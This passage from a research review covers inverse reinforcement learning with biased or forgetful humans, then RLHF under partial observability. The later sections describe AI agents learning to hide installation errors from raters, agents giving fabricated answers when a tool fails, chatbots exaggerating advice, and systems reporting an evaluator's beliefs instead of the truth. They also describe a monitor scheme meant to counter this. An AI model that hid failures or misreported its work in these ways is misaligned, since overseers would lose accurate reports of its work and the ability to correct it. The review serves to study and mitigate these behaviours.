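- With $\theta = 0.4$, they stay to look several times. A single sighting has only a 22% chance of lasting three steps, but if they have three sightings, there is a 52% chance that at least one lasts.
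- With $\theta = 0.7$, they set off, forget, and go back to check.
- With $\theta = 1$, they don't bother looking and guess.

An observer who assumed perfect memory would probably conclude that the person went back because they liked the room, a mistake much like the invented liking for the notice board. Zhu and colleagues' observer instead estimates $\theta$ from the person's movements. The average error of its estimates fell by 90% within 45 steps and was below 0.01 after 100. An assistant built on these estimates learned to leave alone people with good memories, remind moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and tell the most forgetful people where to go.

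The observer in these tests already knew the maze, the goal and how memories disappear. The simulated people had also learned to plan around their forgetfulness, which is why they stayed for extra looks. Someone who is surprised every time they forget a password hasn't learned this, so they don't quite fit this model either.

### Misjudging what actions do

Some people set a thermostat to 28 degrees because they think the room will reach 20 sooner, although most heating systems warm a room no faster at a higher setting. They can see the temperature, so nothing about the state is hidden from them. They are wrong about what the dial does, and an observer who assumes they understand it will infer that they like a very hot room.

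Wu and colleagues' forager had a mistake of this kind as well as hidden facts to work out. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, study the mistake on its own. They first watch a person do tasks whose rewards are known, and find the beliefs about actions, $T_\phi$, that best explain what the person did:

$$\max_\phi \sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_i(a \mid s) \quad \text{where} \quad Q_i(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T_\phi(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big].$$

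Here $i$ indexes the tasks, $R_i$ is the known reward for each, and $\pi_i$ is the softmax policy over $Q_i$. The equation on the right is the soft Bellman equation from earlier, with the person's beliefs in place of the true transition probabilities. Once the observer has $T_\phi$, they can use it to infer unknown rewards in new tasks.

Watching someone do one known task isn't enough to infer what they believe their actions do. If they are always heading for the same spot, the observer can explain any behaviour by supposing the person thinks every action leads straight there. Several tasks with different goals rule this out, because a single set of beliefs has to explain the person's behaviour in all of them.

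In a simulated grid world, standard IRL failed to learn the rewards of people with false beliefs about their moves, but IRL that used the fitted beliefs succeeded. Reddy and colleagues also tried estimating beliefs and rewards together, which did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, with nine possible landing sites as the known tasks. The players crashed often, and a slower version of the game's physics best explained their play. To help them, a program worked out at each moment where the player's action would have taken the lander in the slower game, and fired the engines to take it there in the real one. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

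This shows that the fitted physics was useful, but it doesn't prove that the players believed the game worked that way. Someone who understands gravity perfectly but reacts slowly would also play as if the game were slower. The difference hardly matters for a program that helps people land, but it would matter to a teacher deciding whether to explain gravity or let the player practise.

### Still learning

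A false belief about actions usually weakens with practice, so the person's behaviour changes while the observer is recording it. Most IRL methods assume that behaviour stays the same. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, dropped this assumption and found that a beginner's behaviour can reveal more about their preferences than an expert's.

In the simplest example, someone presses one of two buttons on a machine. The left button usually gives an apple and the right one a banana, but with probability $\varepsilon$ the machine swaps them. Suppose the person's favourite fruit is worth 1 to them and the other −1, and that $\alpha = 2$.

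An expert who knows the odds presses the button for their favourite 98% of the time when $\varepsilon = 0$, and 69% of the time when $\varepsilon = 0.4$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the buttons are equally good, so an observer can't learn the expert's taste from their choices. A beginner presses the first button at random. If they like the fruit it gives them, they give the button a value of 1 and press it again with probability 0.88, and if they dislike the fruit, they switch with probability 0.88. An observer who sees which fruit came out can learn the beginner's taste from the second press, whatever $\varepsilon$ is. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ this works because the beginner mistakenly treats luck as evidence about which button is better.

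Giles and Chan also used the refundable deposits described earlier to build a problem in which an expert behaves identically under four possible reward functions. The observer learned nothing about which function was right from watching the expert, but identified it almost with certainty from watching a beginner whose choices were fairly reliable, because the beginner reacted to each deposit as it arrived.

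In a slippery 5 × 5 grid with 25 possible reward functions, beginners were more informative than experts when choices were noisy, but less informative when choices were reliable. The beginners' advantage also depends on the observer knowing that the person is learning. After 181 attempts, an observer that treated a beginner as an expert had barely raised the probability of the true reward function above its initial 4%. Getting the details of the learning wrong did less harm. For one type of beginner, the observer still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% under most of the learning rules it could assume.

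The early attempts misled the observer most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. But an observer who can model the learning should record the rehearsal too. (All of Giles and Chan's beginners were simulated, and the observer considered only a short list of reward functions.)

#### What a learner's choices can reveal

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove more general results. In one example, a recommendation system tries to infer the taste of a person who is still finding out which films they enjoy. The system has a record of what the person chooses but not of how much they enjoy it.

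They begin with a very weak assumption, that the person's average loss from not always choosing the best option fades over time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this means

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[R_{\text{best}} - R(a_t)\big] \le f(T),$$

where $R_{\text{best}}$ is the reward of the best option, $a_t$ is the person's choice at step $t$, and $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$. The left side is called regret, and a person who satisfies the condition is a no-regret learner.

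The observer can recover the best option by guessing, at each step, that the learner's last choice is their favourite. Someone who followed these guesses would lose at most $1 + f(T)$ in total, because they would be copying the learner one step late. With several states, the bound is $|S| + f(T)$.

An observer cannot always recover the full reward function from a no-regret learner's choices. For any method the observer uses, there is a no-regret learner for whom the total error in the inferred rewards grows in proportion to the number of steps, $T$. The proof uses a person who always picks the same one of two films. They may love it and get nothing from the other (rewards of 1 and 0), or they may like both equally (rewards of ½ each). Both explanations fit the person's choices however long the observer watches. Whatever the observer guesses, the error averages at least 0.35 per step under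 at least one of these explanations.

This person hardly needs to learn anything. Someone who had to try both films first might reveal more, but the no-regret condition doesn't guarantee it.

**A softmax learner reveals more.** Now suppose the person makes softmax choices based on their current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates approach the truth, with a total error of at most $f(T)$. They keep choosing worse options now and then, and how often they do so shows how much worse those options are. The observer can count how often the person has chosen each option and take logarithms to get the rewards, up to a constant. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error after $n$ choices among $|A|$ options is at most

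$$\frac{2}{\alpha\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2|A|n/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{f(n)}{\kappa\, n}.$$

The first term is the error from a limited sample, and the second comes from the person's own early mistakes. The number $\kappa$ is the probability of the rarest choice. Both terms shrink towards zero as long as $\kappa$ doesn't, but the bound can be loose. With five options, $\kappa = 0.02$, $\alpha = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $f(n) = \sqrt{n}$, the bound is 5.9 after 10,000 choices, which is more than the largest possible difference between the rewards. After a million choices it is about 0.7.

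This method counts choices but ignores their order, so it doesn't use the reactions that made Giles and Chan's beginners so informative. An observer who knows how the person learns should be able to infer their preferences better.

### Paying attention at a cost

A shopper who could save 50p by comparing two labels, and doesn't, may not care about 50p or may not think it worth the effort of reading. A POMDP can include the effort, but the observer has to specify in advance what each look would reveal. In the theory of rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims pioneered, the person chooses how closely to look:

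$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{o \sim q}\Big[\max_a \sum_x P(x \mid o)\,u(x,a)\Big] - C(q).$$

Here $x$ is the true state, $q$ gives the probability of noticing $o$ in each state, $u$ is the person's utility, and $C(q)$ is the penalty for attending that closely. The observer sees only the states and the actions, and has to infer both $u$ and $C$.

*Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2019) tests whether any utility and cost of attention could explain a set of choices. The choices must meet two conditions. First, given what the person seems to have known when they chose an action, no other action should have been better on average. Second, the person shouldn't have been able to gain overall by swapping the attention they gave to one kind of decision with the attention they gave to another.

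They applied the test to about 140,000 videos, treating the viewers of each category as one person. The state was whether a video had more than 10,000 views after a day. The action was one of six combinations of how many comments it had after two days and how far likes outnumbered dislikes. When the attention cost could take any form, 10 of the 18 categories passed when paired with each other. Those 10 contained 90% of the videos but made up only 45 of the 153 possible pairs. Only two categories passed exactly with Sims's standard cost, which is proportional to the information gained, so the result depended heavily on the freedom to choose a cost.

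The fitted utilities predicted commenting behaviour with 83% accuracy, and Hoiles and colleagues conclude that users prefer to comment on popular videos. But in their data, the number of comments grows roughly as the number of views to the power 0.88, so a video with ten times the views gets only about 7.6 times the comments, and each view is about 24% less likely to produce one. This suggests that popular videos get more comments because more people watch them. The method models a crowd as a single person, so an effect of the crowd's size can look like a preference.

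*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models attention in individual drivers. Each simulated driver plans with a picture of the road that leaves out some objects, and balances the risk of leaving an object out against the effort of tracking it. Drivers can also have habits, such as ignoring ice.

The researchers generated 100 trips by a simulated driver who tended to overlook ice, then fitted standard IRL to them. The fit could include a bonus for driving on ice between traffic cones, and could adjust the randomness of the choices and the discount factor. The original driver crossed the two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted driver largely avoided one of them. The fitted driver was also more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Adding a preference for ice therefore couldn't reproduce the behaviour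 of a driver who didn't notice it. A more flexible reward function might have come closer, but it still wouldn't have captured that a driver who overlooks something overlooks it for the whole trip.

Some habits are also hard to detect. In a test with 1,000 simulated drivers, Banerjee and colleagues could estimate the drivers' tendency to ignore ice or cones quite well, but not their tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers watched for parked cars whatever their habits.

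### Giving in to temptation

A person who smokes every day but wants to quit may know everything relevant and still act against their own plans. To cover such cases, Evans and colleagues model people who can be inconsistent over time and can also have false beliefs.

The inconsistency comes from hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward that is $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$. With $k = 1$ and steps of a day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44 now, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. They will therefore plan to wait for the larger sum, then change their mind on day 30. The exponential discounting in an ordinary MDP never causes such reversals.

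For a person who knows the state, the expected utility of an action at delay $d$ is

$$EU_d(s,a) = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{d+1}(s',a')\big].$$

People differ in how they predict their own next action, $a'$. A naive person assumes they will weigh things as they do now, so they compute $a'$ at delay $d+1$. A sophisticated person knows they will be tempted when the time comes, so they compute $a'$ at delay 0. If the person is also unsure of the state, the formula averages over their beliefs about it.

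#### The donut shop

Evans and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid of streets containing a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Each place gives one payoff on arrival and another a step later. The numbers here are invented. A donut is worth 8 at first and −4 afterwards, and a meal at the café is worth 2 at first and 10 afterwards. With $k = 1$:

| | Value at the start | Value at the second donut shop's door |
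|---|---|---|
| First donut shop, 3 steps away | 1.20 | |
| Second donut shop, 4 steps away | 0.93 | 6.00 |
| Café by the short route, 6 steps | 1.54 | 3.17 |
| Café by the long route, 8 steps | 1.22 | |

A naive person sets off for the café by the short route, which passes the second donut shop, and goes in for a donut. A sophisticated person foresees this and takes the long route. An observer who assumes consistent planning can explain either path only by assuming random error. A consistent planner who wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer shop, and one who wanted the café would have taken the short route all the way.

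The observer in Evans and colleagues' model considers every combination of utilities, starting beliefs, discount rate $k$, noise level $\alpha$, and type of planner (consistent, naive or sophisticated). It initially treats all values within set limits as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to compute a joint posterior over the combinations. The posterior shows which values are plausible together. For example, if the person who stopped for a donut was naive, they must value the café more than the donut, but not by enough to have resisted the donut.

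#### How people explain the same paths

In a first experiment, 120 volunteers knew that the person was well informed and had usually chosen the café before. They rated temptation the most plausible explanation of the naive path, and avoiding temptation the most plausible explanation of the sophisticated path.

The second experiment removed this background information, and volunteers wrote their own explanations. Thirty-one people saw the naive path and 40 saw the sophisticated one, now with the noodle shop closed. Volunteers now cited false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. For the naive path, they suggested that the person didn't know about the nearer donut shop or preferred the second one. For the sophisticated path, they suggested that the person had been heading for the noodle shop and found it closed. The model also assigned these explanations a higher probability,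 because temptation produces the observed paths only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

In the third experiment, 50 volunteers saw three trips by the same person, two ending at a donut shop and one at the café. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of the volunteers agreed. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers a preference for donuts and treats the café trip as noise.

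The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Evans and colleagues give a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but the 95% margin for 50 yes-or-no answers is about 14, so the result of 27 people against 23 is compatible with an even split. The answers do show that many people don't equate what someone chooses most often with what they value most.

### What a richer model costs

Adding a bias to the model lets it explain real mistakes, but also lets more reward functions fit. For example, if the other payoffs are fixed and random error is ignored, no value of the café's later payoff fits the naive path when $k = 0$. When $k = 1$, any value from 7.3 to 21.3 fits. When $k$ can be anything up to 3, the range widens to about 3.4 to 67.

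In all of these cases the café is worth more in total than the donut, so the observer knows which one the person prefers. But if the person might not have known about the nearer donut shop, they may have wanted a donut all along, and the observer can no longer tell which they prefer. Mindermann and Armstrong's result covers the extreme case, in which the observer allows for every possible bias and any reward function fits the behaviour.

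By contrast, Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* that wrongly assuming a person is rational can give a worse estimate of the reward than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. They also argue that an observer with the right model can use the way people are irrational to learn what they want. Giles and Chan's beginners are a good example.

The two positions are compatible, because the benefits depend on knowing the bias. Reddy and colleagues learned their players' beliefs from tasks with known goals. Banerjee and colleagues assumed the rewards were known, as did Zhu and colleagues. Evans and colleagues inferred everything together, but in a tiny world with strict limits on each quantity, and often found that several explanations fitted. It is therefore safest to measure a bias where the person's goal is clear, then use it to infer their goals elsewhere. This works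 only if the bias carries over, which it may not, since someone who can't resist donuts may have no trouble saving for a pension.

Even a correct model of how a person gives in to temptation may not be enough to infer their preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that if a person discounts hyperbolically, even unlimited data on their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their reward function to identify the best policy for it.

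It is also unclear what "best" means for such a person. In Skalse and Abate's example, joining a gym has a utility of −1, exercising has a utility of −16, and the benefits, which arrive one step after exercising, have a utility of 30. With $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so the person joins. Once they are at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home. An assistant that knew all these numbers would still have to decide whether to encourage them to stay, and more data about their behaviour wouldn't settle that question.

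## When people judge AI systems they can only partly observe

In the cases so far, people revealed their preferences by acting for themselves. Developers also learn what people want by asking them to rate what an AI system has done. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of outputs. Developers fit a reward function to the comparisons and train the system to score well on it. Here the training algorithm is the observer that infers the rater's preferences.

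Anyone inferring preferences from these judgments still has to assume something about what the person knew. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Raters watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A standard reward model assumes the rater saw what actually happened, so it learns that they like a hand in front of a ball. A partial-information model links the approval to what the rater thought had happened, so it learns that they want the hand to grasp the ball.

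### Rating what seems to have happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what the standard method learns from raters who see only part of what happened. The AI system acts in an MDP and sees the true state. A run is a sequence of states $\vec{s}$, and its return $G(\vec{s})$ is the discounted sum of its rewards. A rater who saw everything would make a softmax choice between two runs based on their returns. With unlimited comparisons from such a rater, the observer could recover $G$ up to a constant, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

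A rater who sees only a log file has to guess what happened. They form a belief $B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})$ from their observations $\vec{o}$ and compare the average returns under that belief. Suppose the observer fits the standard model anyway, and each run always produces the same observations, $O(\vec{s})$. The observer then recovers the return the rater believes in:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}\,'} B(\vec{s}\,' \mid O(\vec{s}))\,G(\vec{s}\,').$$

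In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The drivers alone are worth 1, and the drivers with CUDA are worth 11. If the CUDA installation visibly fails, the total is −4. If the agent hides the failure by suppressing error messages, the total is −5, and the log is the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers.

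Suppose the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees no mention of CUDA in the log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. The rater values such a log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True average return | Average return the rater believes in |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries to install CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
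| Tries to install CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide its errors. To prevent this, the rater would have to be more than 83% sure that a failure occurred when the log doesn't mention CUDA.

Once the agent has learned to hide errors, a log like that always conceals a failure, so the rater's 50% estimate is wrong. A rater who knew this would value the agent's behaviour at 3.0, its true return. Lang and colleagues show more generally that the gap disappears if the rater reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the agent behaves. But training keeps changing the agent's behaviour, so the rater's knowledge of it may be out of date.

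Deceptive inflation is a failure in which the agent's policy looks better to raters than the best policy does and leads them to overestimate its return by more on average. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

A very suspicious rater can cause a different problem. Suppose the CUDA installation works only 10% of the time, and the rater is 90% sure that a log with no mention of CUDA conceals a failure. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but the rater values the resulting log at −4.4. Attempting the CUDA installation openly is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. This is called overjustification, because the agent accepts a lower true return to reduce the rater's underestimation.

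Whenever RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one, at least one of these failures must occur. The return the rater believes in equals the true return plus any overestimation minus any underestimation. If a policy looks better than the best one but is really worse, then overestimation must have risen or underestimation must have fallen. (The theorem assumes that the same run always produces the same observations.)

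*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes language-model agents that give a fluent, plausible answer when a tool fails, instead of reporting the failure. The paper suggests that one cause is training for answers that look helpful and complete. But it also notes that tool errors often appear as brief messages with no instructions about how to respond, so an agent may carry on as if the tool had worked. A hidden failure therefore does not prove that raters' mistaken beliefs taught the agent to hide it.

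### What a model of the rater's beliefs can recover

If the observer knows what raters believe when they see each log, it can fit the comparisons with the average returns under those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that this narrows the possible return functions to

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad \text{where } \sum_{\vec{s}} B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})\,G'(\vec{s}) = 0 \text{ for every } \vec{o}.$$

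Here $c$ is a constant, and $G'$ must be a return function that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. If $G' = 0$ is the only solution, the ratings determine everything that matters for choosing a policy.

In the CUDA example, other rewards also fit the rater's comparisons. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the rater thinks these two cases are equally likely, the observer could add 100 to the value of success with errors suppressed and subtract 100 from the value of success with errors shown. Every comparison would stay the same, but an agent trained on this reward would suppress errors. Unlike the refundable deposits described earlier, this ambiguity can change the best policy.

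The ambiguity disappears in a second example, in which an agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, an add-on. By default the log shows only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as no attempt. But the observer can work out from other, unambiguous logs that Python alone is worth 1. Suppose the rater is 90% confident that a log with no mention of NumPy means success, and values that log at 5.5. Success must then be worth 6, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5.

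Lang and colleagues tried four versions of these examples with a simulated rater. The standard method chose the wrong behaviour in all four. The method that modelled the rater's beliefs chose wrongly in only one, but the theory guarantees its success only in the two NumPy versions, and the researchers attribute its success in one CUDA version to luck.

They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportionally small error in the inferred returns. The constant of proportionality can be large when very different return functions lead to almost the same ratings. (Zolnouri and Cayci's error analysis concerned a learner who was missing information, whereas here it is the rater.)

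### When the belief model is inexact

Lang and Forré describe a rater's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw, because nobody who rates a long coding session assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events. The true value of a session is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the rater likes that feature. The rating uses the same weights but applies them to the features the rater thinks are present.

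One of the paper's examples concerns a rater who misses a security flaw. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a valid program is worth 1 and a flaw subtracts 5. A rater who misses the flaw in a valid program gives it 1, although its true value is -4. If the rater never notices flaws, the ratings contain no information about how the rater values them, so a reward function that favours flaws fits the ratings as well as the true one.

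Suppose the rater also scores a similar program, notices its flaw, and gives it −4. An observer who knows which flaw the rater missed can infer that a flaw subtracts 5 and correct the first program's value to −4. An observer who assumes that the rater noticed both flaws has to explain why two similar programs got 1 and −4, and would estimate by least squares that a flaw subtracts only 2.5.

Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine the values of all possible runs if the features the rater perceives on different occasions are varied enough. Specifically, the true features of every run must be a weighted sum of these perceived features. The rater can miss a type of fault most of the time, as long as they sometimes recognise it.

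In practice the observer won't know exactly which features the rater uses. Lang and Forré show that an inexact model can still recover the correct values under two conditions:

- For every reward function the rater might have, the observer's model must contain one that produces the same true values and the same ratings. Lang and Forré then say that it "covers" the rater's model.
- The observer's model must not be ambiguous, so that every reward function in it that fits the ratings gives the same true values.

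A broader model is more likely to cover the rater's, but it is also more likely to leave the rewards ambiguous. Suppose a robot hand has to press a button, and the rater can't tell some runs from their mirror images. The observer can infer the correct values from the ratings if it assumes that mirror-image positions are equally good, but if it allows their rewards to differ, it can't determine them separately.

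Lang and Forré suggest using a language model's internal features, since researchers have found that these often represent human concepts in a simple, linear way. The observer would show the model only what the rater saw and fit weights on its internal features to predict the ratings. The observer would then show the model the full record and use the same weights to compute the true value.

If the rater only lacks information, the proposal is almost ordinary RLHF, except that during fitting the reward model is given only what the rater saw. But if the rater saw the code and didn't understand it, the language model has to misunderstand it in the same way. Lang and Forré suggest prompting it to think like a typical evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They acknowledge that a language model may imitate someone's mistakes in what it writes while representing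 the truth internally. They leave testing the proposal to future work.

### Letting raters see what happened next

Another approach is to give raters more information, which makes the assumption of full information more accurate. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this for advice. A rater who has just received advice has to guess how well it will turn out, and a chatbot can raise that guess, and so its rating, by making its recommendations sound better than they are.

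Their main test is a simulated shop. The chatbot can see the prices and features of three products, but the shopper, who might want a television with 8K resolution, has to ask about them. In the standard version, the shopper gives a rating straight after the conversation. In the hindsight version, the shopper first decides what to buy and learns whether it meets their requirement. During training, the language model Llama-3.1-70B played the shoppers, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training in each version.

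They then recruited 200 people to try chatbots based on a smaller model, Llama-3-8B. For each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used the version trained on immediate ratings and ten used the version trained with hindsight. True utility was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

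| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. Hindsight training also helped outside shopping. On TrustLLM, a general test of trustworthiness, it raised the model's average score for avoiding hallucinations from 0.44 before training to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings lowered it to 0.43.

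The participants were told what to look for, and it was easy to check whether a product met those requirements, whereas advice about a career or an illness may take years to prove right or wrong. People who bought nothing also received no new information, so they couldn't use their second rating to penalise a chatbot that had wrongly put them off a good product.

Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes help even when the simulation is inaccurate, because nothing the chatbot tells the shopper can change the simulation's errors. This removes the incentive to exaggerate. But if the simulation overrates certain products, a chatbot could presumably still gain by steering people towards them.

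### Why a helpful assistant might withhold information

A person acting alone never expects to do worse by receiving free information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this is still true when the person has an AI assistant with the same reward function. Only the person knows that function, and each side sees only part of the state.

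Such an assistant often has good reason to reveal errors. Suppose it tries to install some software and succeeds half the time. The person can then run an experiment that gains 1 if the software is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment loses 0.5 on average, so they don't run it. With a log, they run it only after a success and gain 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore turns logging on. The agent trained by RLHF hid its errors because its reward depended on the rater's impression, whereas this assistant's reward depends on the actual outcome.

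Emmons and colleagues identify three situations in which even this assistant does better by withholding or altering what the person sees.

In one case, the assistant knows something the person doesn't and can't tell them directly. Suppose the person is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with their other programs. The assistant can remove the incompatible versions so that the person chooses one that works. If the person knows that the assistant does this, they learn more from the shorter list than from the full one. If the assistant can freely explain what it knows, it never needs to remove anything.

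In another case, the assistant is trying to learn the person's preferences. Suppose the person is choosing between two computers that differ only in processor brand, which they hardly care about. They care much more about whether a computer is built for graphics work, and the assistant will later have to make that choice for them. It can learn which kind they prefer by making one of the computers look like a graphics machine. It doesn't need to do this if the person can tell it their preference.

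In the third situation, the person makes softmax mistakes. Suppose a command has two settings, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary shows which setting is better, and the full manual also shows by how much. With $\alpha = 1$, a person who reads the summary compares an expected value of 4 with 0 and gets 3.93 on average. A person who reads the manual gets 3.86 on average, because they pick the wrong setting 27% of the time when the difference is 1.

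This last result depends on treating the randomness as error. If the randomness comes from reasons the assistant can't see, as in the economists' version of softmax choice, the smoothed maximum from the soft Bellman equation measures how well the person does. This maximum averages 4.16 with the manual and 4.02 with the summary, so the assistant should provide the manual.

An observer who infers preferences from people's choices also needs to know which options an assistant has hidden. As with the shop the person had never heard of, failing to choose a hidden option doesn't show that the person dislikes it.

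### Modelling ignorance or reducing it

If raters are given more information, the observer doesn't need to know their beliefs. In the CUDA example, a rater who could see whether the agent had suppressed errors and whether CUDA was working would value every option correctly. But checking takes time on every run, and a rater may not understand what they are shown.

Using a belief model doesn't make each rating more work, but someone has to find out what raters believe and update the model as the AI system's behaviour changes. The model also can't recover a distinction that never affects a rating. Lang and colleagues show that some reward functions that fit the ratings under a correct belief model lead to even worse behaviour than the standard method.

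The two approaches can be combined. A developer could ask raters to judge a small share of runs twice, first from the usual log and then after a full check. The developer could use the difference between the two ratings to help infer what the raters had believed, and the ratings after the full check to learn how much they dislike the faults they usually miss. Liang and colleagues' study already collected ratings before and after the outcome.

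Raters could also ask the AI system what it did, but its answers may suffer from the same problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an evaluator who trains an AI system to answer questions but sometimes makes mistakes. If those mistakes follow a pattern that the system can learn, a sufficiently capable system will learn to report what the evaluator believes instead of what is true. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, the system may learn to do this, and the difference will show only when the evaluator is later wrong.

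Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, tested a way to give the evaluator more information about an agent's behaviour. They used recent but small language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They argue that belief models don't suit open-ended tasks, because someone has to specify the possible beliefs by hand. Instead, they train a second AI system, a monitor, to read the full record of what an agent did and point out any deception. A separate verifier checks the monitor's claims, and the agent loses reward for each claim the verifier confirms.

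The penalty has to be larger than what the agent gains by deceiving. In the first CUDA example, hiding errors raised the rater's estimate of the return from 3.5 to 4.5. If the monitor can catch only hidden failures, which happen in half the runs, the penalty for each one would have to be more than 2.

In role-playing tasks, the method reduced deception 26.0% more effectively than the best alternative. It also raised the rate of success without deception by 15.3% on a question-answering task and 39.8% on a shopping task. The gains persisted when the monitor was much less capable than the agent. Li and colleagues compared their method with other forms of reinforcement learning and monitoring, so the results don't show how well a belief model like Lang and Forré's would do on the same tasks.
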